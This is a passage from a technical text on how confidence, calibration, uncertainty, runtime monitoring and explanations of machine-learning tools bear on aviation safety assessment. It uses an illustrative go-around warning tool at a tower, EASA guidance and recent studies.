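If the warning rate stayed at 82 per cent, the supplier would need more than 700 such go-arounds to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 80 per cent, and the tower would take about ten years to record them. The supplier would do better to improve the model than to wait for more data. If a new version warned of 62 of the 68, the lower confidence limit would be about 83 per cent and the test would support the claim, provided the supplier had not used those 68 cases to improve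 the model.

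## Confidence levels and their use in risk assessment

The supplier's lower confidence limit of 73 per cent described how precisely 68 test cases measure a warning rate. A controller who asks how much confidence to place in a warning wants something else, namely how likely it is that this aircraft will go around. Engineers use the word for other quantities too, and a risk assessment that mixes them up can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. (All figures for the tower and its tool are again illustrative.)

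### Scores, probabilities, uncertainty and assurance

The network's output, p, is a score between 0 and 1, but the equations do not guarantee that it matches a frequency. Because go-arounds are rare, developers may train on equal numbers of go-arounds and landings. Suppose the supplier did this, and the scores were accurate for that balanced mix. A score of 0.80 would then mean odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a go-around. At the tower only 3 approaches in 1,000 end in a go-around, so the real odds would be 4 × 0.003/0.997, or about 0.012, which is a probability of 1.2 per cent. A controller who read the score as a probability would overestimate the risk more than sixtyfold.

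A score is a calibrated probability when it matches observed frequencies, so that about 30 in 100 approaches with a score of 0.30 end in a go-around. An uncertainty estimate describes how far off that probability might be. For example, two approaches might both score 0.30 when the records contain 1,000 approaches like the first, of which 300 ended in a go-around, and 10 like the second, of which 3 did. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 27 to 33 per cent for the first and from 7 to 65 per cent for the second, but the display would show 0.30 for both.

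The assurance level governs how much development evidence the supplier must produce, and it depends on the consequences of failure, not on any single output. EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools used by approved organisations in its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities. If people rely on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without checking it independently, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A confidence score does not show how carefully a tool was developed, since even a carelessly built prototype can display 0.99. Under Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, EASA also allows no reduction of the assurance level for items within a learned component, so a supplier cannot offer high confidence scores in place of development evidence.

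### Noisy outcomes and missing data

Issue 02 divides uncertainty into two types. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, including sensor noise and wrong labels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example when the training data do not cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) or when the ODD itself is incomplete. In the example of the two approaches, the uncertainty about the first is mostly aleatory. Another thousand records would narrow the interval, but nobody could predict which of the next ten such aircraft will go around. The second has a great deal of epistemic uncertainty, which more records would reduce.

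EASA expects applicants to list the sources of uncertainty and classify each as aleatory or epistemic. They should then reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as practicable and assess what remains at system level. Learning assurance addresses epistemic uncertainty.

Whether uncertainty is aleatory depends on which inputs the designers chose. The tower's model has no input for gusts, so a go-around caused by a gust appears random to anyone who sees only the four readings. More records of the same kind would not help predict it, but a gust reading might. A supplier that attributes every unexplained go-around to noise could easily overlook a missing sensor.

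### EASA's confidence objectives

Under EXP-04 in Issue 02, the applicant should design the system so that it can indicate the level of confidence in its output, "based on actual measurements or on quantification of the level of uncertainty". Under EXP-07, a monitor should check whether outputs are within a specified operational level of confidence. EASA explains that an AI system's outputs may not always be fully reliable, and that the confidence level should be included in the explanations "as needed". The tower's tool might therefore compute a confidence level that controllers never see. Under EXP-08, the system must make the monitor's results available for recording.

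To meet EXP-07, the supplier has to choose a confidence level and define what happens below it. For example, the tool could withhold a prediction when several versions of the network differ by more than 0.20. Neither objective specifies how accurate the confidence indication must be, so an uncalibrated score might satisfy EXP-04. The Concept Paper calls calibration important in its section on surrogate models, which imitate slower simulations, but it circularly defines a calibrated model as one that produces calibrated probabilities. The tower would benefit from writing its own calibration requirement into the contract.

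This wording could change when EASA finalises Proposed Issue 03. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for smaller aeroplanes, requires applicants to comply with each applicable objective of the older Issue 01. EASA wrote the special condition because the certification specifications did not adequately cover explainability and ethics.

### Measuring calibration

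The supplier runs the tool on 300,000 recorded approaches from several airports. The tool gives 1,000 warnings with a stated probability of about 0.80, and 640 of these were followed by a go-around. The stated probability was therefore too high by 16 percentage points (0.80 − 0.64). This gap is too large to be explained by chance, because the margin of error for 1,000 warnings is about 3 points. If there had been 25 warnings and 16 go-arounds, the observed rate would also be 64 per cent, but the confidence interval would run from about 43 to 82 per cent, and the supplier could not rule out that the tool was calibrated.

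To get one figure for the whole tool, engineers often sort the predictions into bins and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of predictions in the bin and N is the total. Suppose the other 299,000 approaches have a stated probability of 0.001 and 299 of them end in a go-around, so their calibration error is zero. The ECE is then (1,000/300,000) × 0.16, or about 0.0005. A supplier could truthfully report a calibration error of 0.05 percentage points for a tool whose warnings give probabilities that are off by 16 percentage points. The tower should ask for the calibration error among warnings separately.

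It should also ask for separate figures for different conditions. Suppose that 750 of the 1,000 warnings used a fresh wind reading and 600 of those were correct, while the other 250 used a reading more than two minutes old and only 40 were correct. The tool's displayed confidence of 0.80 is calibrated for fresh readings, with which 80 per cent of warnings were correct, but badly overconfident for old ones, with which only 16 per cent were. If the supplier changed the displayed figure to 0.64 to match the overall accuracy, the new figure would be too low for warnings based on fresh readings and still far too high for those based on old ones.

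Calibration alone does not make a tool useful. If the tool gave every approach a probability of 0.003, it would be calibrated on average, but its predictions would not distinguish one approach from another. Researchers therefore also measure sharpness, which is how narrow or decisive the predictions are.

The supplier should measure calibration on recordings made before controllers saw any warnings. Once the tool is in use, a false warning can cause a go-around and then count as correct, which makes the tool look better calibrated than it is.

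### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose the tool warns of 80 per cent of go-arounds and gives a false alarm on only 1 per cent of the approaches that would have landed. Both figures sound good. In 10,000 approaches with 30 go-arounds, they produce these results:

| | Go-around | Landing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 24 | 100 | 124 |
| No warning | 6 | 9,870 | 9,876 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

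Only 24 of the 124 warnings are correct, or about one in five. Landings are so common that false alarms on 1 per cent of them outnumber all the go-arounds. To make half the warnings correct without missing more go-arounds, the supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.24 per cent. The tower in this example is invented, but go-arounds were only slightly more common in the JFK records that Ding and colleagues used. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about one in four warnings would be correct at JFK.

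The table also allows a quick check of calibration. The tool warns only when p is 0.30 or more, so if p were calibrated, a go-around should follow at least 30 per cent of the warnings, or 37 of the 124. It followed only 24, so the stated probabilities are almost certainly too high.

When the tool gives no alert, the chance of a go-around is 6 in 9,876, or about one in 1,650, compared with one in 333 for all approaches. The lack of an alert is therefore informative, but a busy tower will still see a go-around without one every week or so.

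### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starts, and often on different samples of the data. If its members disagree about an approach, the data have not settled the answer. Suppose the supplier trains five networks. For one approach they give 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, and for another 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.48 and 0.70. Both sets average 0.30. The variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

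p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The left side is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for both approaches. The last term, which measures disagreement, is 0.0002 for the first approach and 0.064 for the second, or about 0.1 per cent and 31 per cent of the total. Engineers use that share as a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that needs less computation, in which a single network runs many times with some of its units switched off at random. Its outputs can vary for the same input, which complicates certification tests unless the developers fix the random choices.

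Agreement among the five networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they all learned from the same records, in which most tailwind approaches went to runway 27. They may all have learned to treat runway 18 as safe, in which case they would agree closely on a wrong answer.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a margin with a stated error rate. It needs a set of n calibration cases that the developers did not use for training. For each case they calculate a score that is larger the worse the prediction was. For an allowed error rate α, they put the scores in ascending order and take the one at position

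k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases and an error rate of 5 per cent, k is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the margin is the 950th score.

For a system that draws a box around a runway in a camera image, the score could be the number of pixels the box must grow on each side to contain the whole runway. If the 950th score is 12 pixels, the system enlarges every new box by 12 pixels on each side. The new image's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 positions among the old scores, so it is within the margin at least 95 per cent of the time. This holds regardless of how the model works or how good it is, though a poor model gets a larger margin.

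The argument requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case could be put in any order without changing their joint probability. Roughly, the new case has to come from the same source, and in the same way, as the calibration cases. If the supplier calibrates on 999 images from three approaches and then uses the system on a fourth, the assumption fails, because images from the same approach resemble each other more than they resemble images from another. It also fails if the weather, the camera or the mix of runways changes.

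A 5 per cent error rate over all approaches would be worthless for the go-around tool, because even a tool that never gave a warning would meet it. The supplier can avoid this by calibrating on go-arounds alone. With the 68 tailwind go-arounds on runway 27, k is 69 × 0.95 = 65.55, rounded up to 66. If the score is 1 − p and the 66th score is 0.93, the tool must warn whenever p is at least 0.07. It would then catch at least 95 per cent of similar go-arounds on average, but the lower threshold would cause many more false warnings.

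Very small error rates require too many calibration cases to be practical. The rule gives a usable position only if the number of calibration cases, n, is at least 1/α − 1, where α is the error rate. An error rate of one in ten million would therefore need 9,999,999 cases. The guarantee also applies to each prediction, not to a whole flight. A landing system that processes 100 images on one approach at a 5 per cent error rate would average about five failures, which may well occur one after another.

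### Tests on images of runways

Recent aviation tests of these methods mostly concern vision-based landing, in which a network finds the runway in camera images. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to two object detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, that they had fine-tuned on aerial images. As in the example above, they enlarged the predicted box so that it contains the true runway at an error rate the user selects. They also proposed a new performance measure, because the usual one, mean average precision, counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one sufficiently, even if it cuts off the end of the runway. They concluded that the method improves reliability and helps to prepare for certification. The reliability claim holds for images like those used for calibration, and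 certification would also require evidence that images in service are like them.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses the uncertainty estimate to reject bad outputs. Its network locates points on the runway and predicts the expected error for each, and the system calculates the aircraft's position and attitude from the points. A check adapted from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a satellite navigation technique, then tests whether the points are consistent with each other. On a dataset of runway images, the network was more accurate than the baseline designs, and its uncertainty estimates were well calibrated, with sub-pixel precision.

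A simplified case shows why calibration matters for this check. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude are six unknowns, which leaves two spare coordinates. The monitor divides each leftover discrepancy by its stated error, squares the results and adds them up. If the errors are normally distributed and correctly stated, the sum exceeds 13.8 about once in 1,000 images, so 13.8 could be the limit for rejecting an output. If the real errors are twice as large as stated, the sum is four times as large, and the monitor rejects e^(−13.8/8), or about 18 per cent, of sound images. If the network overstates its errors, the monitor misses real faults. Even with correct calibration, the check cannot detect when the network has picked out the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, because all four corners fit together perfectly even though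 the calculated position is wrong.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) groups conformal prediction, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout into one family of monitors, which discard overly uncertain outputs without relying on the model's own confidence score. Another family checks whether outputs are coherent, for example whether a predicted box has a plausible shape or an object keeps appearing and disappearing. The paper illustrates the monitors with runway detection, under operating conditions that include distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, vertical path angles from 2.2 to 3.8 degrees below the horizontal, and lateral path angles up to 4 degrees to either side. Most of these limits concern the aircraft's position relative to the runway, which a vision-based system is itself supposed to work out. A monitor that checks them must therefore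 use another source of position or rely on the image alone.

### Confidence as an estimate of likelihood

European rules already require air traffic service providers to allow for uncertainty when they compare a risk with their safety criteria. For quantitative assessments, EASA says that the performance figures of a learned component should give a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode occurs. Software is not usually treated this way, and EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging.

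The tower cannot enter p in its risk matrix, because p is the probability of a go-around and the hazard is a go-around without a warning. The tower has 300 go-arounds a year, and at a miss rate of 20 per cent the tool would miss 60 of them. One go-around in 150 has led to a loss of separation, so if controllers hold departures whenever they see a warning, the tower should expect 0.4 losses per 100,000 approaches, which meets the target of fewer than one.

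A conservative estimate allows for the small sample. If the miss rate comes from 6 misses in 30 go-arounds, the true rate could be as high as about 36 per cent (95 per cent confidence), which would raise the expected number of losses to about 0.7. That is still acceptable, but it leaves little room for other errors, such as a few controllers ignoring the warnings.

Calibrated probabilities could help where the tower has no outcome data yet. The tower can calculate the expected number of missed go-arounds before any have happened by adding up these probabilities over all approaches without a warning. But this works only if the probabilities remain calibrated under the new conditions, which is hardest to establish where the tower has the fewest records.

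### Confidence as a trigger for handing over

A confidence level can also determine when the tool should leave a prediction to people. With a Level 1 tool, the controller makes the decision anyway, so the tool hands over by displaying "no prediction", and the controller returns to the rule of holding departures. The supplier should not use p as the trigger, because a go-around that the tool missed may have had a p of 0.02, which looks like a confident prediction of a landing. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is a better candidate.

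Suppose the tool withholds its prediction on the 500 approaches in 10,000 where the networks disagree most, and that these include four of the six go-arounds it would have missed. A random 500 would include only 0.3 of them on average, so disagreement helps identify the misses. The misses fall from 60 to 20 a year and the expected losses from 0.4 to 0.13, but controllers have to hold departures on 5,000 approaches a year. Unusual wind is likely to cause both disagreement among the networks and extra work for controllers, so the tool may withhold predictions most often when controllers have the least time. The later section on explanations shown to pilots and controllers covers how controllers react to the confidence they see.

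### Confident errors outside the ODD

A model can be most confident where it has no data. The tower's ODD covers approach speeds from 110 to 170 knots. Suppose a light aircraft approaches at 80 knots, 320 feet above the standard path, with a 12-knot tailwind. The readable formula gives z = −6.5 + 3.6 − 5.4 + 1.6 = −6.7, or a probability of 0.1 per cent. The low speed cancels the effect of the tailwind and the height because the formula extends a straight line fitted to airliners. The neural network does much the same, because far enough outside its data its units stop switching on or off, its last sum changes in a straight line, and p usually moves towards 0 or 1. All the members of an ensemble may move the same way. Conformal prediction gives no protection either, since the calibration cases did not include light aircraft.

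This is worse for safety than a tool that stops working, because the display looks normal and the controller has no reason to fall back on the holding rule. The team therefore records the missing warning for an aircraft outside the ODD as a separate hazard. If 200 slow aircraft arrive each year and 1 per cent go around, the tool misses two go-arounds and adds about 0.01 expected losses, which is negligible. If a flying school moves to the airport, slow aircraft might make 5,000 of the 100,000 approaches each year, and 4 per cent of them might go around because students are practising. Those 200 go-arounds alone would bring about 1.3 expected losses, which is above the target even if the tool never missed an airliner's go-around.

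EASA expects monitors that detect inputs outside the ODD, along with functions that keep the operation safe when this happens. It considers such monitoring relatively simple for a few readings and much harder for images. For images, it mentions a separate out-of-distribution discriminator, a program that judges whether an input resembles the training data. For the tower, checking that the speed is at least 110 knots would catch the light aircraft but not the rare combination of a 12-knot tailwind and runway 18. EXP-05 covers this case too, because it requires the monitor to check the distribution of the inputs as well as their range.

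The supplier should run the input check before the confidence check of EXP-07, and display "no prediction" if either fails. If the confidence check came first and could clear an approach by itself, the light aircraft would pass with a stated go-around risk of 0.1 per cent.

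## Explainable models that search operational data for hazards

The go-around tool is part of the operation, and the tower's safety team assesses it as a possible source of risk. A safety office can also use a model for its own work, to search thousands of recordings or reports for hazards that nobody has listed yet. No controller acts on such a model's output within seconds, but an error may lead the office to overlook a hazard or to drop a control that was working. Analysts also read the explanation differently, as information about the operation. If a chart shows that the model relies heavily on staffing, a manager will be tempted to conclude that staffing causes the risk. (All figures for the tower are again illustrative.)

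### From recordings to a hazard entry

Safety offices draw mainly on flight data, surveillance data and occurrence reports. In flight data monitoring, an airline collects the parameters recorded on each flight and looks for exceedances (deviations from set limits). In *Beyond the Blue Skies* (2024), Halawi, Miller and Holley explain how this monitoring feeds into a safety management system. An airline can act on a single serious event at once, but the data become more valuable over time, when they show a trend across many crews.

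Suppose the tower's safety office trains a model on a year of radar tracks to predict which approaches will become unstable. An approach is unstable if the aircraft's speed, path, rate of descent or landing configuration is outside its limits at a set height. The model rates a group of late-evening approaches as high risk, and an attribution chart links the rating to a short turn onto the final approach. An analyst replays 30 of the recordings and talks to the controllers, who explain that they shorten the turn to land everyone before the airport closes. The analyst then records as a hazard that, late in the evening, controllers turn aircraft onto the final approach too close to the runway. The analyst used the chart to choose which recordings to replay, but the evidence for the hazard comes from the replays and the controllers' account.

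Dubois's *EASA, FAA And IATA Plan Growing AI Use For Incident Analysis* reports that all three organisations increasingly use AI to process incident reports. In a presentation on safety data management, EASA described a semi-automated tool that proposes categories for the European Risk Classification Scheme, such as the potential loss of life and the safety barriers involved.

### A risk forecast for air traffic control

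In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Risk Forecasting in Air Traffic Control*, Rodrigues and Creen (2026) trained several models to predict incidents from workload, weather, staffing and similar inputs. Their best model, which combined many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.93, meaning it ranked a random case with an incident above a random case without one 93 per cent of the time. Logistic regression reached 0.86. According to the abstract, the inputs with the largest Shapley values were, in order, controller workload, weather severity, sector complexity and staffing. The chart in the paper places controller experience and staffing above sector complexity.

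Rodrigues and Creen generated all the data to resemble real operations, so the ranking describes their simulated world and not the risks at any real tower. For example, the number of go-arounds in the last hour came last of the 19 inputs in the chart, but this doesn't show that a real tower can safely stop monitoring go-arounds. Rodrigues and Creen take the agreement between the ranking and human factors theory as a sign of credibility, but the same theory presumably guided the design of the data. The study does show that the method can recover a plausible pattern, which is a reasonable test before anyone applies it to real records.

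Rodrigues and Creen also calculated the net benefit of alerts, which rewards hits and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

net benefit = hits/N − (false alarms/N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of cases and t is the predicted risk at which the model gives an alert. The net benefit peaked at about 0.015, at a threshold of 7 per cent. For example, 20 hits and 66 false alarms in 1,000 controller sessions would give that value. The paper interprets it as 10 to 15 accidents that the model may prevent per 1,000 sessions. This overstates the result, because a correct forecast prevents an accident only if someone acts on it successfully.

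The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The model's net benefit never exceeded about 0.015, but it stayed above that of always alerting, even at a threshold of 1 per cent. Incidents must therefore have occurred in fewer than about 2.5 per cent of cases. Assigning the average risk to every case would then give a Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) of at most 0.024. The best model scored 0.058, which is worse, and calibration improved its score by only about 10 per cent. The two results may come from different versions of the data. A safety office should rerun the calculation before adopting the method.

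### Unstable approaches and hard landings

In the doctoral thesis *From the reconceptualisation of the safety event*, Toti (2024) used real data from 37,722 flights by an airline's Embraer fleet in 2016, of which 316 (0.84 per cent) had an unstable approach. Toti merged 102 variables from operational, crew and flight data records and trained a decision tree, which produced 67 readable rules for unstable approaches. Under one rule, an approach is unstable if the flight was making up a departure delay, flew too fast between 5,000 and 3,000 feet, and then set its landing flaps late, with at least one severe deviation. The rule has a stated confidence of 100 per cent.

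The tree's accuracy was 99.2 per cent. To balance the two classes, Toti added artificial unstable approaches made by blending real ones. The thesis describes this step before the split into training and test data. If Toti worked in that order, the test set contained near-copies of training cases, and the accuracy is weak evidence of how the tree would perform on new flights. If the test set instead kept the real event rate, a model that called every approach stable would have been just as accurate.

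The same step affects the rules. The rule about delay, speed and flaps covers 773 records, although the airline had only 316 unstable approaches. If the classes were fully balanced, each real event would correspond to about 118 records, and the rule would rest on about seven real approaches. That may be enough to justify examining those flights, but the rule's "100 per cent" is not the probability that the next such flight will be unstable.

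The rule is also partly circular, since a correct landing configuration is one of the criteria for a stable approach. It cannot support Toti's suggestion of screening flights before departure, because nobody knows then how the crew will set the flaps. Toti reports separately that late flap settings and unstable approaches rose and fell together at two airlines from 2018 to 2020. At the smaller airline, late settings went from 1.30 to 0.54 and then 0.90 per 1,000 flights, and unstable approaches from 1.37 to 0.64 and then 1.25. This makes late flap settings a useful indicator, but it does not explain why crews set the flaps late. One former pilot and safety expert reviewed a selection of the rules and found them clear, but the airline never used the model in operation.

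*Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026) applies language models to hard landings, using data recorded on Airbus A320s. A landing counts as hard if the aircraft's vertical acceleration exceeds a threshold that varies by aircraft type. Because a language model cannot easily use long series of sensor readings, the method first extracts physical indicators, such as the rate of descent in the last 20 feet. An explanation based on that indicator would be physically sound, because a fast descent just before touchdown produces a hard impact. A safety office would still need to find out why the aircraft was descending so fast.

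### Scenarios from incident reports

NASA runs the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and other aviation staff. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) used 9,964 of these reports to develop and test a tool called HaGen. An analyst names an outcome, such as an evasive manoeuvre. A language model then writes a scenario consisting of a list of factors (such as weather, phase of flight and human factors) and a narrative that connects them.

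The researchers tested 12 configurations of three small language models. The configuration they selected gave invalid output in 13 per cent of attempts, for example by describing a different outcome from the one requested. In a second version, HaGen+, a search algorithm chooses the factors and the language model writes only the narrative. This eliminated invalid factor lists. Neither version would suit the tower's main hazard, loss of separation, because it always involves two aircraft and the researchers left out the data fields about a second aircraft to keep the prompts short.

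Each scenario has a plausibility score, which rises with the share of its factor combinations that have occurred with the same outcome before. Suppose a scenario combines gusts with a late runway change, and past reports link each of them to evasive manoeuvres, but never both together. The score adds the share of single factors with a precedent (2/2) to the share of pairs with one (0/1), which gives 1 out of a possible 2. The paper also presents a second formula as equivalent, but it gives 2/3, so users need to know which version the software calculates. Under either formula, one precedent for a combination raises the score as much as a thousand would. Mascia and colleagues stress that plausibility is not probability, so a safety team cannot use the score as a likelihood in its risk matrix.

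### A link to a report is a different kind of explanation

HaGen also links each scenario to the most similar reports among 1,993 that the researchers had set aside for testing. A link shows that something similar has happened before, which helps an analyst judge whether the scenario is realistic. The linked reports are not the sources of the text. In the selected configuration, the prompt contained three other reports as examples. The similarity is only moderate. If a scenario and its closest report each had 13 factors, about eight would match at the average distance the researchers measured.

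A tool that summarises a single report can link to that report, which differs from attributing the summary to particular words in it. Suppose a summary states that the crew were not told about a departing aircraft, when the report states that they were not told about a runway change. An attribution chart might highlight the words "not told" in the report. That could be a faithful account of how the model produced the sentence, but the analyst would still not notice the error. With a link, the analyst can open the report and see that the summary is wrong, although the link does not show why the model made the mistake or whether it will make it again.

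For hazard identification, a link to the original report is usually more useful than an explanation of the model, because the analyst mainly needs to know what happened at the airport. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of about 240 aviation professionals, suggests keeping the original reports alongside AI-generated summaries. The original reports are still limited to what the reporter noticed and chose to write down.

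### Why a model's reliance on a factor does not make it a cause

A model can rely on a factor that has no effect on the risk, or even one that reduces it. Suppose the tower puts an assistant controller on duty mostly when the forecast is for gusts. Over a year, its approaches include these numbers of unstable ones:

| Wind | Assistant on duty | No assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gusty | 640 of 16,000 (4.0%) | 200 of 4,000 (5.0%) |
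| Steady | 32 of 8,000 (0.4%) | 360 of 72,000 (0.5%) |
| All approaches | 672 of 24,000 (2.8%) | 560 of 76,000 (0.7%) |

If the model's inputs include the duty roster but not the gusts, it will predict a risk of 2.8 per cent with an assistant and 0.7 per cent without. The average is 1.2 per cent, so the chart attributes plus 1.6 percentage points to the assistant. The chart is faithful to the model, and the predictions will be accurate as long as the tower keeps rostering assistants in the same way. But gusts are a confounder, a factor that influences both the presence of an assistant and the outcome. Within each kind of wind, approaches with an assistant were unstable a fifth less often. If that reduction is the assistant's real effect, abolishing the post because of the chart would raise the number of unstable approaches from 1,232 to 1,400 a year.

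Adding gusts to the model may not correct the chart. The model would correctly predict 4.0 per cent for a gusty approach with an assistant. The average is 4.2 per cent when only the gusts are known, 2.8 per cent when only the assistant is known, and 1.2 per cent when neither is known. If credit is calculated from these averages, the assistant receives ½ × (2.8 − 1.2) + ½ × (4.0 − 4.2), or plus 0.7 points, so the chart would still show the assistant raising the risk. The analyst should instead compare approaches in the same wind, as in the table.

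Researchers in other fields give the same warning. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that an input may have a high SHAP value because it is a proxy for an unmeasured factor. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) adds that accurate Shapley values can still mislead users about causes. For example, one of Toti's rules for unstable approaches includes captains aged 43 or over. The rule alone cannot show whether age itself matters or whether older captains fly different routes at different times of day.

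### What voluntary reports leave out

Uneven reporting can distort the data before a model analyses them. Suppose 50 conflicts occur in 80,000 approaches by day and 50 in 20,000 at night, so the risk per approach is four times as high at night. If the day shift reports 40 per cent of its conflicts and the tired night shift reports 10 per cent, the office receives 20 reports from the day and 5 from the night. Both work out to one report per 4,000 approaches, so the difference in risk is hidden even after the office adjusts for traffic.

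ASRS reports are biased towards hazards that someone noticed and survived, as Mascia and colleagues acknowledge, so catastrophic events are under-represented. They built and tested HaGen on the same collection, so a scenario gets a good realism score if it resembles what people usually report. The collection also contains no uneventful flights. A model trained only on reports can therefore learn how reported events differ, but not how often a condition leads to an event. Flight data and radar recordings also cover routine operations and can fill part of this gap, but they do not show whether a controller was tired or had misheard a callsign.

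### Evidence needed before changing a control

If the tower's office suspects that assistants reduce unstable approaches, it should first check a sample of recordings to rule out data errors and inputs that restate the outcome. Then it should compare approaches made in similar conditions with and without an assistant, and ask controllers how an assistant could have this effect. If they suggest a plausible mechanism, such as fewer late turns, the office can test it on the following year's recordings. If late turns are not rarer when an assistant is present, the explanation is probably wrong.

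A trial would give stronger evidence, but the tower would need about 6,700 gusty approaches with an assistant and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 5 to 4 per cent. It should not withdraw assistants on gusty days for the trial, since that might endanger aircraft. It could add assistants on randomly chosen gusty days that now have none, but only 4,000 approaches a year fall on such days, so the trial would take more than three years. A trial that measured losses of separation would be impractical, because detecting a fall from two to one per 100,000 approaches would take about 47 years. Safety offices therefore have to work with precursors such as unstable approaches, and they need separate evidence that the precursor leads to the accident they want to prevent.

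Removing an existing control should require much more evidence than adding one. The tower could reasonably add an assistant based on the table and the controllers' account, because doing so is cheap and easy to reverse. In both cases, participants in the Flight Safety Foundation forum would want a person to review the finding before it triggers any action, and the organisation to measure afterwards whether the change improved safety.

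### When the tool itself needs qualification

As the previous section mentioned, EASA wants a tool qualified if people rely on its output in safety-related work without independently checking it. The same 2026 conference paper adds that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. This position is not yet a rule, but a safety office can apply it now.

Verifying a search tool's output is harder than it looks, because the reports it leaves out also need checking. If an airline receives 10,000 reports a year and analysts verify only the 500 that its tool selects, the airline is relying on the tool to have set aside the other 9,500 correctly. If analysts read a random 299 of those 9,500 and find no overlooked hazard, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of them contain one, which could still mean about 95 reports. The check must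 also be independent of the tool, so analysts need to read the original reports and not only the tool's summaries.

HaGen poses fewer problems if analysts use it only for additional ideas, because they review every scenario and keep their usual methods of finding hazards. If the airline stopped using those methods and assumed that no hazard existed where HaGen produced no scenario, the tool would need qualification or a second search by other means. Relying on it this way would be especially risky for new kinds of hazard, because scenarios with no precedent in the reports get low plausibility scores.

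## Explanations shown to pilots and controllers

When a go-around warning appears, the tower controller has seconds to decide whether to release a departure, and any explanation on the display has to help with that decision. In safety management terms, such an explanation is a risk control. It should lead the controller to act on sound warnings and to discount those that rest on a bad wind reading or some other fault. It can also fail, and a misleading explanation may be worse than none. (All figures for the tower and its tool are again illustrative.)

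### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief about a tool, and reliance means acting on its output. A controller may distrust the go-around tool and still follow it at the end of a long shift, when checking takes too much effort. Reliance is justified if the evidence available at the time supports the output. Over-reliance means following a faulty output, and under-reliance means ignoring a sound one. The outcome alone does not show whether reliance was justified. When a perfectly calibrated tool gives a go-around a probability of 0.30, the aircraft will still land seven times in ten, so a landing does not prove that the warning was faulty.

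In its 2026 conference paper, EASA recognises that operators may over-trust or under-trust AI outputs. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper mostly treats explanation as a way to build trust, although EASA adds that an explanation of a malfunction "will not positively influence" the user's trust. EASA could have gone further and said that an explanation can work as intended by lowering trust. For example, if the explanation reveals that the wind sensor has failed, the controller should trust the warning less.

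Suppose the tower tests three displays in a simulator. Each display gives 80 warnings, of which 40 are valid and 40 are based on an outdated wind reading. A correct decision is to follow a valid warning or reject a faulty one.

| Display | Sound warnings followed | Faulty warnings followed | All warnings followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 55% | 52 of 80 |
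| Warning with an attribution chart | 36 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 75% | 52 of 80 |
| Warning with a short reason and the age of the wind reading | 34 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 53% | 66 of 80 |

With the chart, controllers follow eight more warnings of each kind, so acceptance rises but their decisions don't improve. The third display has the lowest acceptance but leads to the best decisions. A supplier that measured only acceptance or stated trust would choose the chart.

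### EASA's five attributes in the tower

EASA assesses operational explanations by their understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. The tower's tool may be exempt from the related objectives because it is probably at Level 1A. But *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) suggested Level 1B for a very similar tool because that tool supports decisions. The tower would be wise to apply the objectives whichever level the authority accepts.

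Under EXP-10, the applicant first characterises the need for explanation of each output that matters to the task. The tower's tool has three such outputs: a warning, "no prediction" and no warning at all. The last is easy to forget because nothing appears on the screen. Beller and colleagues stress that the absence of a go-around prediction does not mean the tool predicts a landing, and that controllers should not base take-off clearances on that absence. The tower has to cover this in training.

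*Understandability* means that the explanation is clear and unambiguous. "Go-around 30%" is ambiguous because one controller may read it as a frequency and another as the tool's confidence in its warning. The *Integrated Risk Framework* from SafeOPS, the research project behind the guidelines, warns that users may treat a forecast as exact information, which could lead to excessive confidence or conflicting clearances. "Go-around possible: fast, high" is easier to understand.

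An explanation has *relevance* if the controller can use it to judge whether the warning is appropriate. The controller can compare "fast, high" with the speed and height on the radar display, but has nothing to compare with a Shapley value of 0.125. EASA suggests six kinds of content, including the system's goals, its usual reasoning, the context in which it was trained and the sources of its data. A controller has no time to read all six. The source and age of the wind reading are probably the most useful, because they can reveal a fault that isn't apparent from the reason given.

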